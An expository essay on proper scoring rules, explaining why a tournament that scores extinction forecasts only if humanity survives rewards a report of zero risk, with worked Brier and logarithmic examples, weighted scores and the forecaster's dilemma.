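# Why scoring forecasts only if humanity survives rewards a forecast of zero extinction risk

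## What is a forecasting score for, and what does extinction do to it?

In a forecasting tournament, people state the probability of future events and earn points or money for accuracy. Past tournaments have covered elections, epidemics and the fall of prime ministers, and some now ask about human extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out by 2100, and an organiser promises to score her forecast at that deadline. If she wants only the best score, she should answer zero, because she will be scored only if humanity survives.

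If humanity dies out, nobody will be there to score the forecaster, so a forecast that was too low can't hurt her score. If humanity survives, the organiser will mark her forecast against the outcome "no extinction", and a lower number will always earn a better mark. She therefore does best by forecasting 0%, whether she believes the risk is 2% or 90%. She may still report what she believes, out of honesty or because people alive today read her forecasts. But the score gives her no reason to, and giving forecasters that reason is a large part of what scores are for.

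The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) put questions about extinction risk to specialists and to "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from artificial intelligence, and that four months of discussion did little to move either side. In most disagreements between forecasters, we can wait to see who was right and give them more credit next time. In a disagreement about extinction, only the more optimistic side could ever get that credit, because nobody would be left to give it to the pessimists if extinction happened.

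### How a score makes honesty pay

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a reported probability and the actual outcome into a score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes two uses. Before the event, the rule gives forecasters a motive to think carefully and be honest. Afterwards, an organiser can use it to measure the quality of forecasts, rank the forecasters and pay the good ones. The first use depends on the second, because a score can't motivate forecasters who don't expect to receive one.

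Meteorologists worked on this problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained from inside the U.S. Weather Bureau that scoring schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system". Working out how a forecast would affect one's score was often easier than working out the weather. He proposed a formula meant to remove the temptation, and it now carries his name. In the form used here, where higher is better, the Brier score is

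1 − (r − x)²

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast earns 1. A forecast of certainty that turns out wrong earns 0. (Brier himself counted errors, so his own scale runs from 0 for perfection to 2 for the worst possible forecast.)

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of rain tomorrow. Call her belief q and the number she reports r. She doesn't know whether it will rain, so she has to compare reports by their expected score, which is the average of the scores in each outcome, weighted by the probabilities she gives those outcomes. If she reports 20%, she scores 0.36 if it rains and 0.96 if it stays dry, so her expected score is 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.84. If she reports zero, she scores 0 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, so her expected score is 0.80. Reporting zero gives her a slightly higher score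 if it stays dry, but a much lower one if it rains, which outweighs the gain even though she thinks rain is unlikely.

| Reported chance of rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if dry | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | minus infinity |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.83 | −0.54 |
| 20% (her belief) | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 | −0.50 |
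| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.83 | −0.53 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.69 |

The pattern holds for every belief. Multiplying out the two outcomes gives an expected Brier score of

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

The middle term reflects how uncertain she is about the weather, and her choice of report cannot change it. The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It is the square of the gap between what she says and what she thinks, so it is zero only when r equals q. A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does strictly worse. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Its scores are penalties, like Brier's, so lower is better, but the property is the same in either direction.

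The other common rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who said there was a 20% chance of rain gets ln 0.2, about −1.61, if it rains, and ln 0.8, about −0.22, if it does not. This rule is also strictly proper, as the last column of the table illustrates, but it treats extreme reports very differently from the Brier score. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 1% and reports zero loses only 0.0001 points in expectation. Under the logarithmic score, the same person would score minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, if the event happened. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

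A scoring rule can easily fail to be proper. For example, dropping the square from Brier's formula gives a linear score, 1 − |r − x|, which depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Under that rule, the rain forecaster expects a score of 0.68 if she reports her 20% and 0.80 if she reports zero. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that the expected linear score is always highest for a report of 0 when the belief is below one half and a report of 1 when it is above. Forecasters call reporting something other than one's belief "hedging", and under the linear score it can raise the expected score unless the belief is exactly 0, one half or 1.

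A proper scoring formula can also be used in a scoring system that is not proper. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such a case at Good Judgment Open, which averaged each forecaster's Brier scores over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". The forecast for the first two weeks makes up the entire score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event does not. Someone who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by opening with a forecast of about 74%. The problem comes from giving one outcome far more weight than the other, not from Brier's formula.

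Brier wrote that a forecaster who tried to beat his system by "putting down only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". He was right about rain, because somebody at the Weather Bureau could look up the outcome of all ten of his sample forecasts, and the average included the three rainy days as well as the seven dry ones.

The effect of dropping cases from an average depends on which cases are dropped. Working it out requires conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Suppose that it rained on 20 out of 100 days. Thirty of the 100 days began with a cloudy morning, and it rained on 15 of those 30. The probability of rain on a day picked at random is 20%. The probability of rain conditional on a cloudy morning is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The second figure leaves out the 70 days that began clear.

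Excluding days from a forecaster's score based on the morning sky does little harm if the forecaster has seen the sky too, but excluding cases based on their outcome can reward bad forecasts. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, discuss how newspapers judge forecasters after a financial crash or an earthquake by asking who saw it coming. They point out that if people check forecasts only after disasters, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Extinction selects cases in the opposite direction, because people can check forecasts only if the calamity did not happen.

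### What extinction takes away

For a forecast of rain to pay out the next day, somebody has to record whether it rained, an organiser has to exist and have points or money to hand over, and the forecaster has to be around to receive them. The reward must also be worth having, so there must be things to buy with the money or people to impress with the points.

Extinction removes all of these together, but for the incentive, losing everyone who could use the reward matters more than losing the recorder and the payer. A program could in principle detect the end of humanity and transfer the prize to the winner's account, but this would make no difference to a dead forecaster. Someone who enters a tournament with a deadline in 2100 may well not live to see it, but she can leave her winnings to her children or a charity and care today about how much they will get. Extinction would remove the heirs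 and charities as well.

Markets have the same problem as tournaments, even though they don't need an organiser to score forecasts. In speculative markets, traders buy and sell claims on future events, but a claim that pays out only after the world has ended is worthless because no one is left to collect. The economist Robin Hanson called this an "obvious problem" in *Refuge Markets*. He argued that if traders are to reveal anything about that risk, they need an asset that exists now and stays valuable until as near the end as possible.

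Extinction is the extreme case of a wider problem, in which an event interferes with the reward for predicting it. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, an online essay about long-range wagers, lists extinction among the conditions that make a bet hard to settle, along with an extreme utopia, an extreme dystopia and a future in which somebody has copied or merged the bettors' minds. Smaller events can cause the same problem. Suppose a forecasting website asks its users whether it will close within five years, and deletes all scores if it does. Or suppose two people bet in dollars on whether the dollar will become worthless. The person who says yes either loses the bet or wins worthless dollars. In each case, the event that makes "yes" correct also removes the reward for saying it, so somebody interested only in the reward does best to say no.

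Those smaller cases can be fixed, though. The two bettors can settle in gold or in tins of food, and another website can keep a copy of the forecasts and publish the scores. These fixes are possible because somebody is still there after the event and has a use for the prize. A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would also leave people to do the scoring, however badly it disrupted their plans.

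### Answers that come late and answers that nobody can score

Extinction affects a forecaster's incentives differently from a long wait for an answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the whole field as one with "slow accuracy feedback", where rigorous answers may take decades. That description fits a question about the world's population in 2100 better than one about extinction.

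A long wait for a score shrinks every possible reward by the same factor, which can reduce a forecaster's effort but doesn't change her best report. Suppose the rain forecaster had to wait so long that she valued each point at a tenth of a point today. An honest report would then be worth 0.084 to her, and a report of zero would be worth 0.080. The honest report is still better because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant makes no substantive difference. But the margin has fallen to 0.004, and she may decide that it doesn't justify an afternoon of research.

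*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) is mainly about questions that never get an answer, especially questions about the effects of policies. For example, nobody will ever observe how many Americans COVID-19 would have killed under a mask mandate that the government never imposed, so no forecast of that number can earn an ordinary score. Without scores, tournament organisers lose their usual way to identify skilled forecasters and pay for careful analysis. Forecasters have little reason to work hard on such a question, but they also have no reason to prefer one false answer to another.

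A question about human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if the answer is "no". In that case, the organiser's successors can eventually score everyone who gave a forecast. If the answer is "yes", nobody will be left to do the scoring. This asymmetry gives forecasters an incentive to report zero risk even if they believe the risk is higher. Neither a delay in scoring nor a complete lack of answers would create that incentive.

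Delay can have a similar effect when one answer would be scored much later than the other. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on the site CSET-Foretell about a question on whether the U.S. government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A "yes" could come at any time and would bring a lot of points. A "no" would probably take five years, and by then, the forecaster wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". Sempere and Lawsen conclude that this person had stopped reporting true probabilities. Neglecting the "no" outcome created a temptation to report too high a probability, whereas extinction questions create the opposite temptation because the neglected answer is "yes".

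A shorter deadline would have helped a good deal with the antitrust question, because the "no" would have come while the forecaster still cared about the points. With extinction, it only shortens the wait. Someone who forecasts the chance of extinction by next December will get her score within about a year if humanity survives, but if humanity goes extinct she will get no score, just as with a deadline of 2100.

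## Why is zero the best report?

When only survivors can score an extinction forecast, x is always 0 and the Brier score reduces to 1 − r². A forecaster who believes that extinction has probability q gives herself a probability of 1 − q of ever being paid, so her expected reward is

(1 − q)(1 − r²)

The first bracket is her estimate of the chance of survival, so her report affects only the second, which shrinks as r rises from zero. If she believes q is 20%, an honest report has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768, and a report of zero has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

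The rain forecaster with the same 20% belief did better by being honest because her expected score included another term, q(1 − (1 − r)²). For an extinction question, this term is the expected reward for warning of an extinction that then happens. The table shows the effect of leaving it out when q is 20%.

| Reported chance of extinction | Expected reward from surviving | Missing term | Total if someone could always pay |
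|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.792 | 0.038 | 0.83 |
| 20% (her belief) | 0.768 | 0.072 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

Raising her report from zero to 20% loses her 0.032 in the world where people survive. It would gain her 0.072 in the world where they don't, which would more than make up for the loss, but her forecast is never scored in that world.

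The logarithmic score gives the same answer. With survivor-only scoring the expected score is

(1 − q) ln(1 − r)

which is also highest at r = 0. For a belief of 20%, honesty has an expected score of −0.18 and a report of zero has an expected score of 0, the best that a logarithmic score can be. Here the missing term is q ln r, which contains the rule's infinite penalty for a mistaken report of zero. That penalty would apply only after extinction, so no forecaster will ever receive it.

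### Zero never earns less

If humanity survives, a report of zero earns 1 and a report of 20% earns 0.96. If humanity dies out, both earn nothing. Zero does at least as well as any other report in each outcome and strictly better if humanity survives, so in game theory terms it "weakly dominates" every other report. Zero is therefore a forecaster's best report as long as she prefers more reward to less and thinks survival is possible. Because the argument doesn't depend on averaging over the outcomes, she doesn't need a definite belief about the risk. Even if she can't decide whether it is 2% or 40%, she does best by reporting zero.

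The incentive to report honestly under an ordinary Brier score is less robust than this incentive to report zero, because it depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and will receive 100 times her Brier score. An honest report earns her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50% earns her 75 either way. If she dislikes risk enough, she will report 50% and take the certain 75. The extinction forecaster faces no such trade-off, because lowering her report raises her reward if humanity survives and makes no difference to it if humanity doesn't.

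How bad the forecaster thinks extinction would be doesn't affect her best report either. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) point out in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* that the probabilities people report can depend on what they value as well as on what they believe. For example, a farmer facing ruin in a drought might bet on drought as a kind of insurance. But the forecaster can't insure herself against extinction, because she is paid only if humanity survives, and extinction would be equally bad for her whatever she reported.

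### Why a different formula does not help

An organiser might hope to restore honesty with a cleverer formula. Let f(r) be any payment that depends on the report and arrives only if humanity survives. The forecaster's expected payment is then

(1 − q) f(r)

The factor 1 − q is the same for every report she could make, so it doesn't change how the reports rank. As long as her belief is below 100%, her best report is the one that makes f(r) largest.

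For example, suppose an organiser offers survivors $100 if they reported zero, $90 if they reported 20% and $50 if they reported 90%. Someone who believes the risk is 1% expects $99, $89.10 or $49.50 from these reports. Someone who believes it is 90% expects $10, $9 or $5. The second person values the offer far less, but both rank the three reports in the same order and choose zero. If the organiser changed the formula to pay most for a report of 30%, both would choose 30%. In either case, the organiser would learn nothing about their beliefs from their reports.

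Therefore, no survivor-only payment can be strictly proper. If honesty is best for someone who believes 20%, f(20%) must be at least as large as f(30%). If it is also best for someone who believes 30%, f(30%) must be at least as large as f(20%), so the two payments must be equal. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of beliefs below 100%. A formula that never penalises honesty must therefore pay the same amount for every such report, which gives nobody a reason to be honest or to think hard.

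Paying in lottery tickets doesn't change this. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a method in which a better score raises a forecaster's chance of winning a single prize. It also works whatever the forecasters' attitudes to risk, so it would solve the problem of Liu and Saona's analyst. But if the draw happens only if humanity survives, the chance of winning is again 1 − q multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on q. The organiser could also make the payment depend on other facts that survivors will know, such as the world's population in 2100. This could reveal what the forecaster expects a surviving world to look like, but q would still affect every option equally. The proof does not cover a payment made before the deadline, which the forecaster can spend whether or not humanity survives.

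Another idea is to increase the reward for correct warnings, to make up for the smaller chance of receiving it. This works when a reward is merely unlikely or late. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study people who care less about a score the longer they have to wait for it. One remedy they consider is to raise later rewards in proportion, although the organiser would need to know how impatient each forecaster is. If a forecaster values a late point at a tenth of an early one, the organiser can award ten points instead of one.

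Decision markets have a similar problem. People forecast what will happen under each of several possible actions, but the organiser can check only the forecasts about the action taken. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters still have reason to be truthful as long as every action has some chance of being selected. If an action has a 5% chance, the scores for forecasts about it can be multiplied by twenty, so that those forecasts matter as much as the others. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) notes that this requirement is awkward in practice, since a lender would sometimes have to make its loan decisions at random.

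Both remedies divide by a small number, and for extinction that number is zero. No promised reward, however large, can make up for that.

### Voided questions, bonuses and minimum forecasts

The organiser might void the question if humanity goes extinct, or give every forecaster a score of zero. The choice can matter for record-keeping because, unlike a voided question, a score of zero pulls down an average. But Lerch and colleagues show that giving some cases a score of zero produces the same ranking of forecasts as leaving them out. The choice doesn't change the incentive either. Even if the organiser gave everyone full marks after extinction, a forecast of zero would still be the best report, because a forecaster's score after extinction still wouldn't depend on her forecast.

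Metaculus warns its question writers against questions that have no clear way to resolve "no". Such a question can realistically only resolve "yes" or be annulled, in which case nobody gets a score. Metaculus says this biases the question and can create bad incentives. An extinction question has the opposite problem, since it can realistically only resolve "no" or go unscored.

Good Judgment Open avoided this problem on its 2022 question *Will climate change be a cause of human extinction by 2100?* by telling forecasters that it would not score their answers, though it might evaluate them in later years. In the terms used above, f(r) was the same for every report. This removed the incentive to report zero, but also any reward for research.

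Adding a fixed bonus for every survivor can change who takes part, but not what they report. Suppose making a forecast takes effort worth 0.5 points. Someone who believes the risk is 20% can report zero and expect a Brier score of 0.80, so she takes part. Someone who believes it is 60% can expect only 0.40, so she stays away. If the organiser adds 0.5 points for every survivor who made a forecast, the second person expects 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.60 and takes part, but she also reports zero. Logarithmic scores need a bonus, because the best possible score is 0 and nobody would make an effort to earn that.

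Scoring forecasters against each other has much the same effect as adding or subtracting a constant. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines its Peer score as the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. A forecaster can't control what the others report, so she still does best by maximizing her own score, which on an extinction question means reporting the lowest probability she can.

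The reward falls steadily as r rises, so the best report is the lowest probability the platform allows. On Metaculus, which accepts probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9%, that is 0.1%. Metaculus's Baseline score is a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. The figures below apply it to a forecaster who believes the risk of extinction is 20%.

| Reported chance of extinction | Score if humanity survives | Score if it does not | Expected, counting both | Expected, survivors only |
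|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the minimum) | +99.9 | −897 | −99 | +80 |
| 20% (her belief) | +68 | −132 | +28 | +54 |

The possible loss of 897 points would normally deter her from answering 0.1%. Without that risk, 0.1% has by far the better expected score. Metaculus advises its users that they will get the best score by giving the probability they believe, not by trying to "game" the scoring, which is true for a question about an election but not for one about extinction.

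A minimum also makes the published forecasts harder to interpret. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had answered jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) on the site. An answer of 0.1% could come from someone who believes the risk is 0.1%, someone who believes it is lower but can't enter a lower number, or someone who believes it is 30% and wants the points. Raising the minimum to 1% or 5% would raise all three answers without making them easier to tell apart.

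### Forecasters who also care about honesty

The result so far applies to someone who cares only about her score. Most people also dislike saying things they don't believe. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies in which people could gain by misreporting something only they knew, and found that people lied surprisingly little. Abeler and colleagues conclude that the main motives for telling the truth are a wish to be honest and a wish to be seen as honest. Hoga and Lehmann infer from this research that forecasters may distort their answers only slightly even when a large distortion would earn them more.

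A simple way to model such a forecaster is to subtract a cost that grows with the square of the gap between her report and her belief. If w is the weight she puts on honesty, she chooses r to maximise

(1 − q)(1 − r²) − w(r − q)²

Her best report is the point at which a further reduction would cost her as much in honesty as it gained her in score. Setting the slope of the expression to zero gives

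r = wq / (w + 1 − q)

If she gives honesty no weight, her best report is zero. For any positive weight w, her best report is above zero but below q, the risk she actually believes, and it approaches q as w grows.

| Her belief, q | Report if w = 0.1 | Report if w = 1 | Report if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 11% | 19% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 33% | 48% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% | 89% |

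For a given weight w, pessimists report a larger fraction of their belief than optimists do. When w is 1, someone who believes the risk is 90% reports 82%, while someone who believes it is 1% reports 0.5%. The pessimist expects she probably won't survive to collect a score, so she has less to gain by lying.

Readers can't observe w, so they can't infer a forecaster's belief from the report. A report of 11% could come from someone who believes 12% and cares a great deal about honesty (w = 10), someone who believes 20% (w = 1), or someone who believes 58% and cares very little about honesty (w = 0.1).

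Under the squared penalty for lying, small lies are almost painless, so everyone shades their forecast a little. Other people may object equally to any lie, whatever its size. If the penalty is fixed in this way, a forecaster will report either exactly what she believes or zero, and she will stay honest as long as the penalty exceeds what she could gain by lying. Under the Brier score that gain is (1 − q)q², which is 0.032 points for a belief of 20% and only 0.0001 for a belief of 1%, so even a tiny penalty would stop someone who believes 1% from lying. Under the logarithmic score, the gains are 0.18 and 0.01. At 1%, the logarithmic gain is about a hundred times the Brier gain. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but improving a forecast from 50% to perfection is worth 0.69 points under the logarithmic score and 0.25 under the Brier score, which is less than three times as much. The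 logarithmic score therefore creates a much stronger temptation to report zero when the risk is small.

How much the forecaster cares about the points also matters, and with a distant deadline she may hardly care at all. Commenters discussed this under *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an online post that collects forecasts from Metaculus. One quoted a Metaculus user who, in a self-described "pseudo humorous comment", had recommended giving the lowest possible probability of extinction by 2100. Another replied that this advice was unpersuasive even for someone who wanted points. By 2100 the user would almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus would be gone, or the points would have lost their value, so the slightest concern for accuracy should outweigh them. A further comment estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus would exist in 2100, a 1% chance that the user would be alive, and a 15%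 chance that the user would still care, for a combined chance of roughly one in ten thousand.

If a point in 2100 is worth only a ten-thousandth of a point today, even a weak preference for honesty keeps the forecaster's report close to her belief. If she believes the risk is 20% and gives honesty a weight of 0.1, she reports 19.98%, compared with 2.2% if she valued the points in full. But the commenter who made this objection conceded that the temptation may matter for questions with shorter horizons. If the deadline were ten years away and she valued the points at half their full value, she would report 4%. A closer deadline therefore gives her more reason to understate the risk, although it usually makes a score a better incentive for honest work.

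## What does survivor-only scoring measure instead?

Survivor-only scoring rewards an honest answer to the question "How likely is extinction by 2100, assuming that humanity survives until then?", even if the organiser left out the assumption. The answer to that question is zero by definition, so it requires no knowledge of pandemics or asteroids. A forecaster who sees some risk of extinction would misreport their belief by answering zero to the question without the assumption.

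### Called-off bets

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. He defined conditional probability using called-off bets, in which both sides take back their stakes unless a stated condition holds. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces the idea to a 1928 typescript. De Finetti imagined betting that a coin would show heads if he threw it, and then not throwing it, in which case he could not claim to have won. In lectures a few years later he used a football bet that is void if the teams draw. Someone who backs team A on those terms is betting that if either team wins, it will be A.

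Suppose a fan thinks team A has a 45% chance of winning, team B has a 30% chance, and there is a 25% chance of a draw. A ticket that pays $1 if A wins and nothing otherwise is worth 45 cents to her. If a draw instead cancels the bet, the ticket is worth 60 cents, because she expects A to win 45 of every 75 matches that don't end in a draw.

De Finetti (1937) derived this price in *La prévision* from the principle that nobody should accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose the fan values the called-off ticket at 70 cents and keeps her other prices. A bookmaker can sell her that ticket, buy an ordinary ticket on A from her for 45 cents, and sell her seven tenths of a ticket that pays $1 if there is no draw, for 52.5 cents. The bookmaker then makes 7.5 cents whether A wins, B wins or the teams draw. The fan can rule out a sure loss of this kind only by pricing the called-off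 ticket at 60 cents.

De Finetti later replaced the bookmaker with a squared-error score, the same rule as Brier's. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that people would set their prices by guessing what the other side believed. With a score, there is no opponent whose beliefs they could guess. For a conditional forecast, de Finetti multiplied the score by 1 if the condition held and by 0 if it did not. Schervish and colleagues note that the expected score is then the probability of the condition times the expected score if the condition holds. A forecaster's report can't change the probability of the condition, so she does best by reporting her conditional probability.

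Survivor-only scoring has this form. The condition is survival, and its probability is the factor 1 − q, which did not affect the best report in any of the earlier formulas. The scoring works like a ticket that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct, sold under a rule that extinction cancels the bet. The ticket can never win, so it is worth nothing however likely the buyer thinks extinction is.

A called-off bet is fine if people want to know the conditional probability. The football fan knows that a draw will cancel her bet, and her 60% is a real forecast of the result if the match isn't drawn. But an organiser who asks for the probability of extinction and scores forecasts only if humanity survives rewards forecasts of the probability of extinction given survival, which is zero.

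### How weights change the best report

A called-off bet either counts in full or doesn't count at all. Gneiting and Ranjan proved a more general result in 2011, which Lerch and colleagues restate. Suppose an organiser takes a proper scoring rule and multiplies each score by a weight, w(y), that depends on the outcome y. If the forecaster believes that outcome y has probability g(y), her best report gives each outcome a probability proportional to

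w(y) × g(y)

She divides these products by their total so that the reported probabilities add up to 100%. (For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, g is a probability density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range.)

The theorem holds because an outcome's weight and probability affect the expected score only through their product. If an organiser doubles the score for one outcome, the forecaster has the same incentives as if she thought that outcome twice as likely relative to the others. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximises her expected score by reporting the probabilities used to calculate it, so she reports the altered ones.

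Survivor-only scoring gives a weight of 1 to every outcome that people survive and 0 to extinction. Suppose a question about this century has three possible answers: extinction, a catastrophe that people survive, and neither.

| Outcome | Her belief | Weight | Belief × weight | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Survivable catastrophe | 15% | 1 | 15% | 16.7% |
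| Neither | 75% | 1 | 75% | 83.3% |

The products add up to 90%, so she divides each by 0.9. Under the logarithmic score, her expected score would be −0.50 if she reported her true beliefs and −0.41 if she reported the numbers in the last column.

Survivor-only scoring measures what she expects if humanity survives. She thinks "neither" is five times as likely as a survivable catastrophe, and her best report keeps that ratio. If she also reported 0% for the survivable catastrophe, she would score minus infinity if it happened, because people would be left to record the score. The scheme also raises her reported chance of a survivable catastrophe above the 15% she believes, which is a sign that it can distort forecasts of events merely correlated with extinction.

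However, you can't work out the 10% from her report. Someone who believes that extinction has a 60% chance, a survivable catastrophe 6.7% and neither 33.3% would report the same three numbers, because the chance of neither is also five times the chance of a survivable catastrophe.

*Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) describes a weighted logarithmic score that Amisano and Giacomini introduced in 2007 to focus on outcomes of special interest, such as large financial losses. Other researchers later noticed that it favours forecasts that give those outcomes too much probability. Survivor-only logarithmic scoring uses the same formula, with survival as the outcome of interest.

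### If somebody sometimes scored extinction

The weight on extinction doesn't have to be exactly zero. Suppose the forecaster thinks that, if humanity went extinct, there would be a small probability e that somebody would still score her forecast and give her a reward that mattered to her. It is hard to say who that would be, but the calculation shows how much scoring it would take to restore honesty. On a yes-or-no question, the theorem gives a best report of

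r = eq / (eq + 1 − q)

If she believes the risk is 20% and e is 10%, she should report 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%.

| Her belief, q | Best report if e = 1% | Best report if e = 10% | Best report if e = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 47% | 82% |

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A belief of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by an e of 10% gives odds of 1 to 40, or 2.4%. The same theorem explains the 74% opening forecast on Good Judgment Open. That forecast counted 26 times as much if the event happened, so a belief of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, became odds of about 2.9 to 1, or 74%.

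As long as e is above zero, people with different beliefs have different best reports, so an organiser who knew e could infer each person's belief from their report. But the inferred belief would depend heavily on the value used for e. If the organiser assumes e is 10%, a report of 2.4% implies a belief of 20%. If e is really 5%, the same report implies 33%, and if it is 1%, it implies 71%.

The incentive not to round the answer down to zero also becomes very weak. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 20% and reports zero loses 0.04 points in expectation if someone is certain to score her after extinction. She loses about 0.0005 points if e is 10%, and about 0.000005 if e is 1%, because the loss shrinks roughly with the square of e.

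### Judging forecasters only after disasters

The opposite rule, which scores forecasts only if a disaster happens, makes 100% the best forecast for anyone who thinks the disaster is possible. Lerch and colleagues call this the "forecaster's dilemma". One of their examples is the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in a case about the failure to warn the public, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

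Lerch and colleagues ran a simulation to show how badly judging only the extreme cases can mislead. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal that a good forecaster can see and noise that nobody can predict. The outcomes followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise accounted for two thirds of the variance. Three forecasters then competed:

- The "perfect" forecaster sees the signal and makes the best possible use of it.
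- The "unconditional" forecaster ignores the signal and gives the same bell curve, centred on 0, every time.
- The "extremist" sees the signal but deliberately adds 2.5 to every forecast.

They compared the forecasters on all the outcomes, then on only the highest 5%, those above 1.64. The numbers below are penalties, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Average error, all cases | Average error, top 5% | Logarithmic penalty, all cases | Logarithmic penalty, top 5% |
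|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but scores best on the extreme cases. Very high outcomes usually need a lot of positive noise as well as a high signal. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, but only a third of that comes from the signal. The perfect forecaster therefore predicts about 0.69 on average, 1.37 too low, while the extremist predicts about 3.19, only 1.13 too high. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal much stronger than the noise, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. The dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict.

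The same thing happened with real data when Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, the best model of growth let the economy's behaviour and volatility change over time. Its logarithmic penalty for forecasts of the current quarter was 0.83, against 1.04 for a simpler model with constant volatility. But in the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model did better, with a penalty of 1.63 against 2.02. When judged only on quarters with unusually high inflation, all four models even appeared to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

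In a 2010 study that Lerch and colleagues discuss, Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern among economists in a *Wall Street Journal* forecasting survey. Those who did well on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall.

Lerch and colleagues conclude that "arguably the only remedy is to consider all available cases". A newspaper or a court can do this by also checking the weeks without earthquakes, which would reveal any false alarms, but survivors can never observe extinction, the case that would prove a forecast of zero wrong.

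### Scores that leave out part of the answer

People sometimes have good reasons to care about only some possible outcomes. An investor might want to compare forecasts of large losses and not care how well they predict small gains. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two scores for this purpose in 2011, the conditional likelihood score and the censored likelihood score. Both are proper, so they avoid the forecaster's dilemma. Could either also repair survivor-only scoring, with survival as the region of interest?

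The conditional likelihood score ignores every case outside the region. When the outcome is inside the region, it divides the forecaster's probabilities by the total she gave to the region and then applies the logarithmic score. In the three-way example, an honest forecaster gives 90% to survival. If a survivable catastrophe happens, the organiser divides her 15% by 90% and gives her the logarithm of the result. If humanity dies out, she gets 0.

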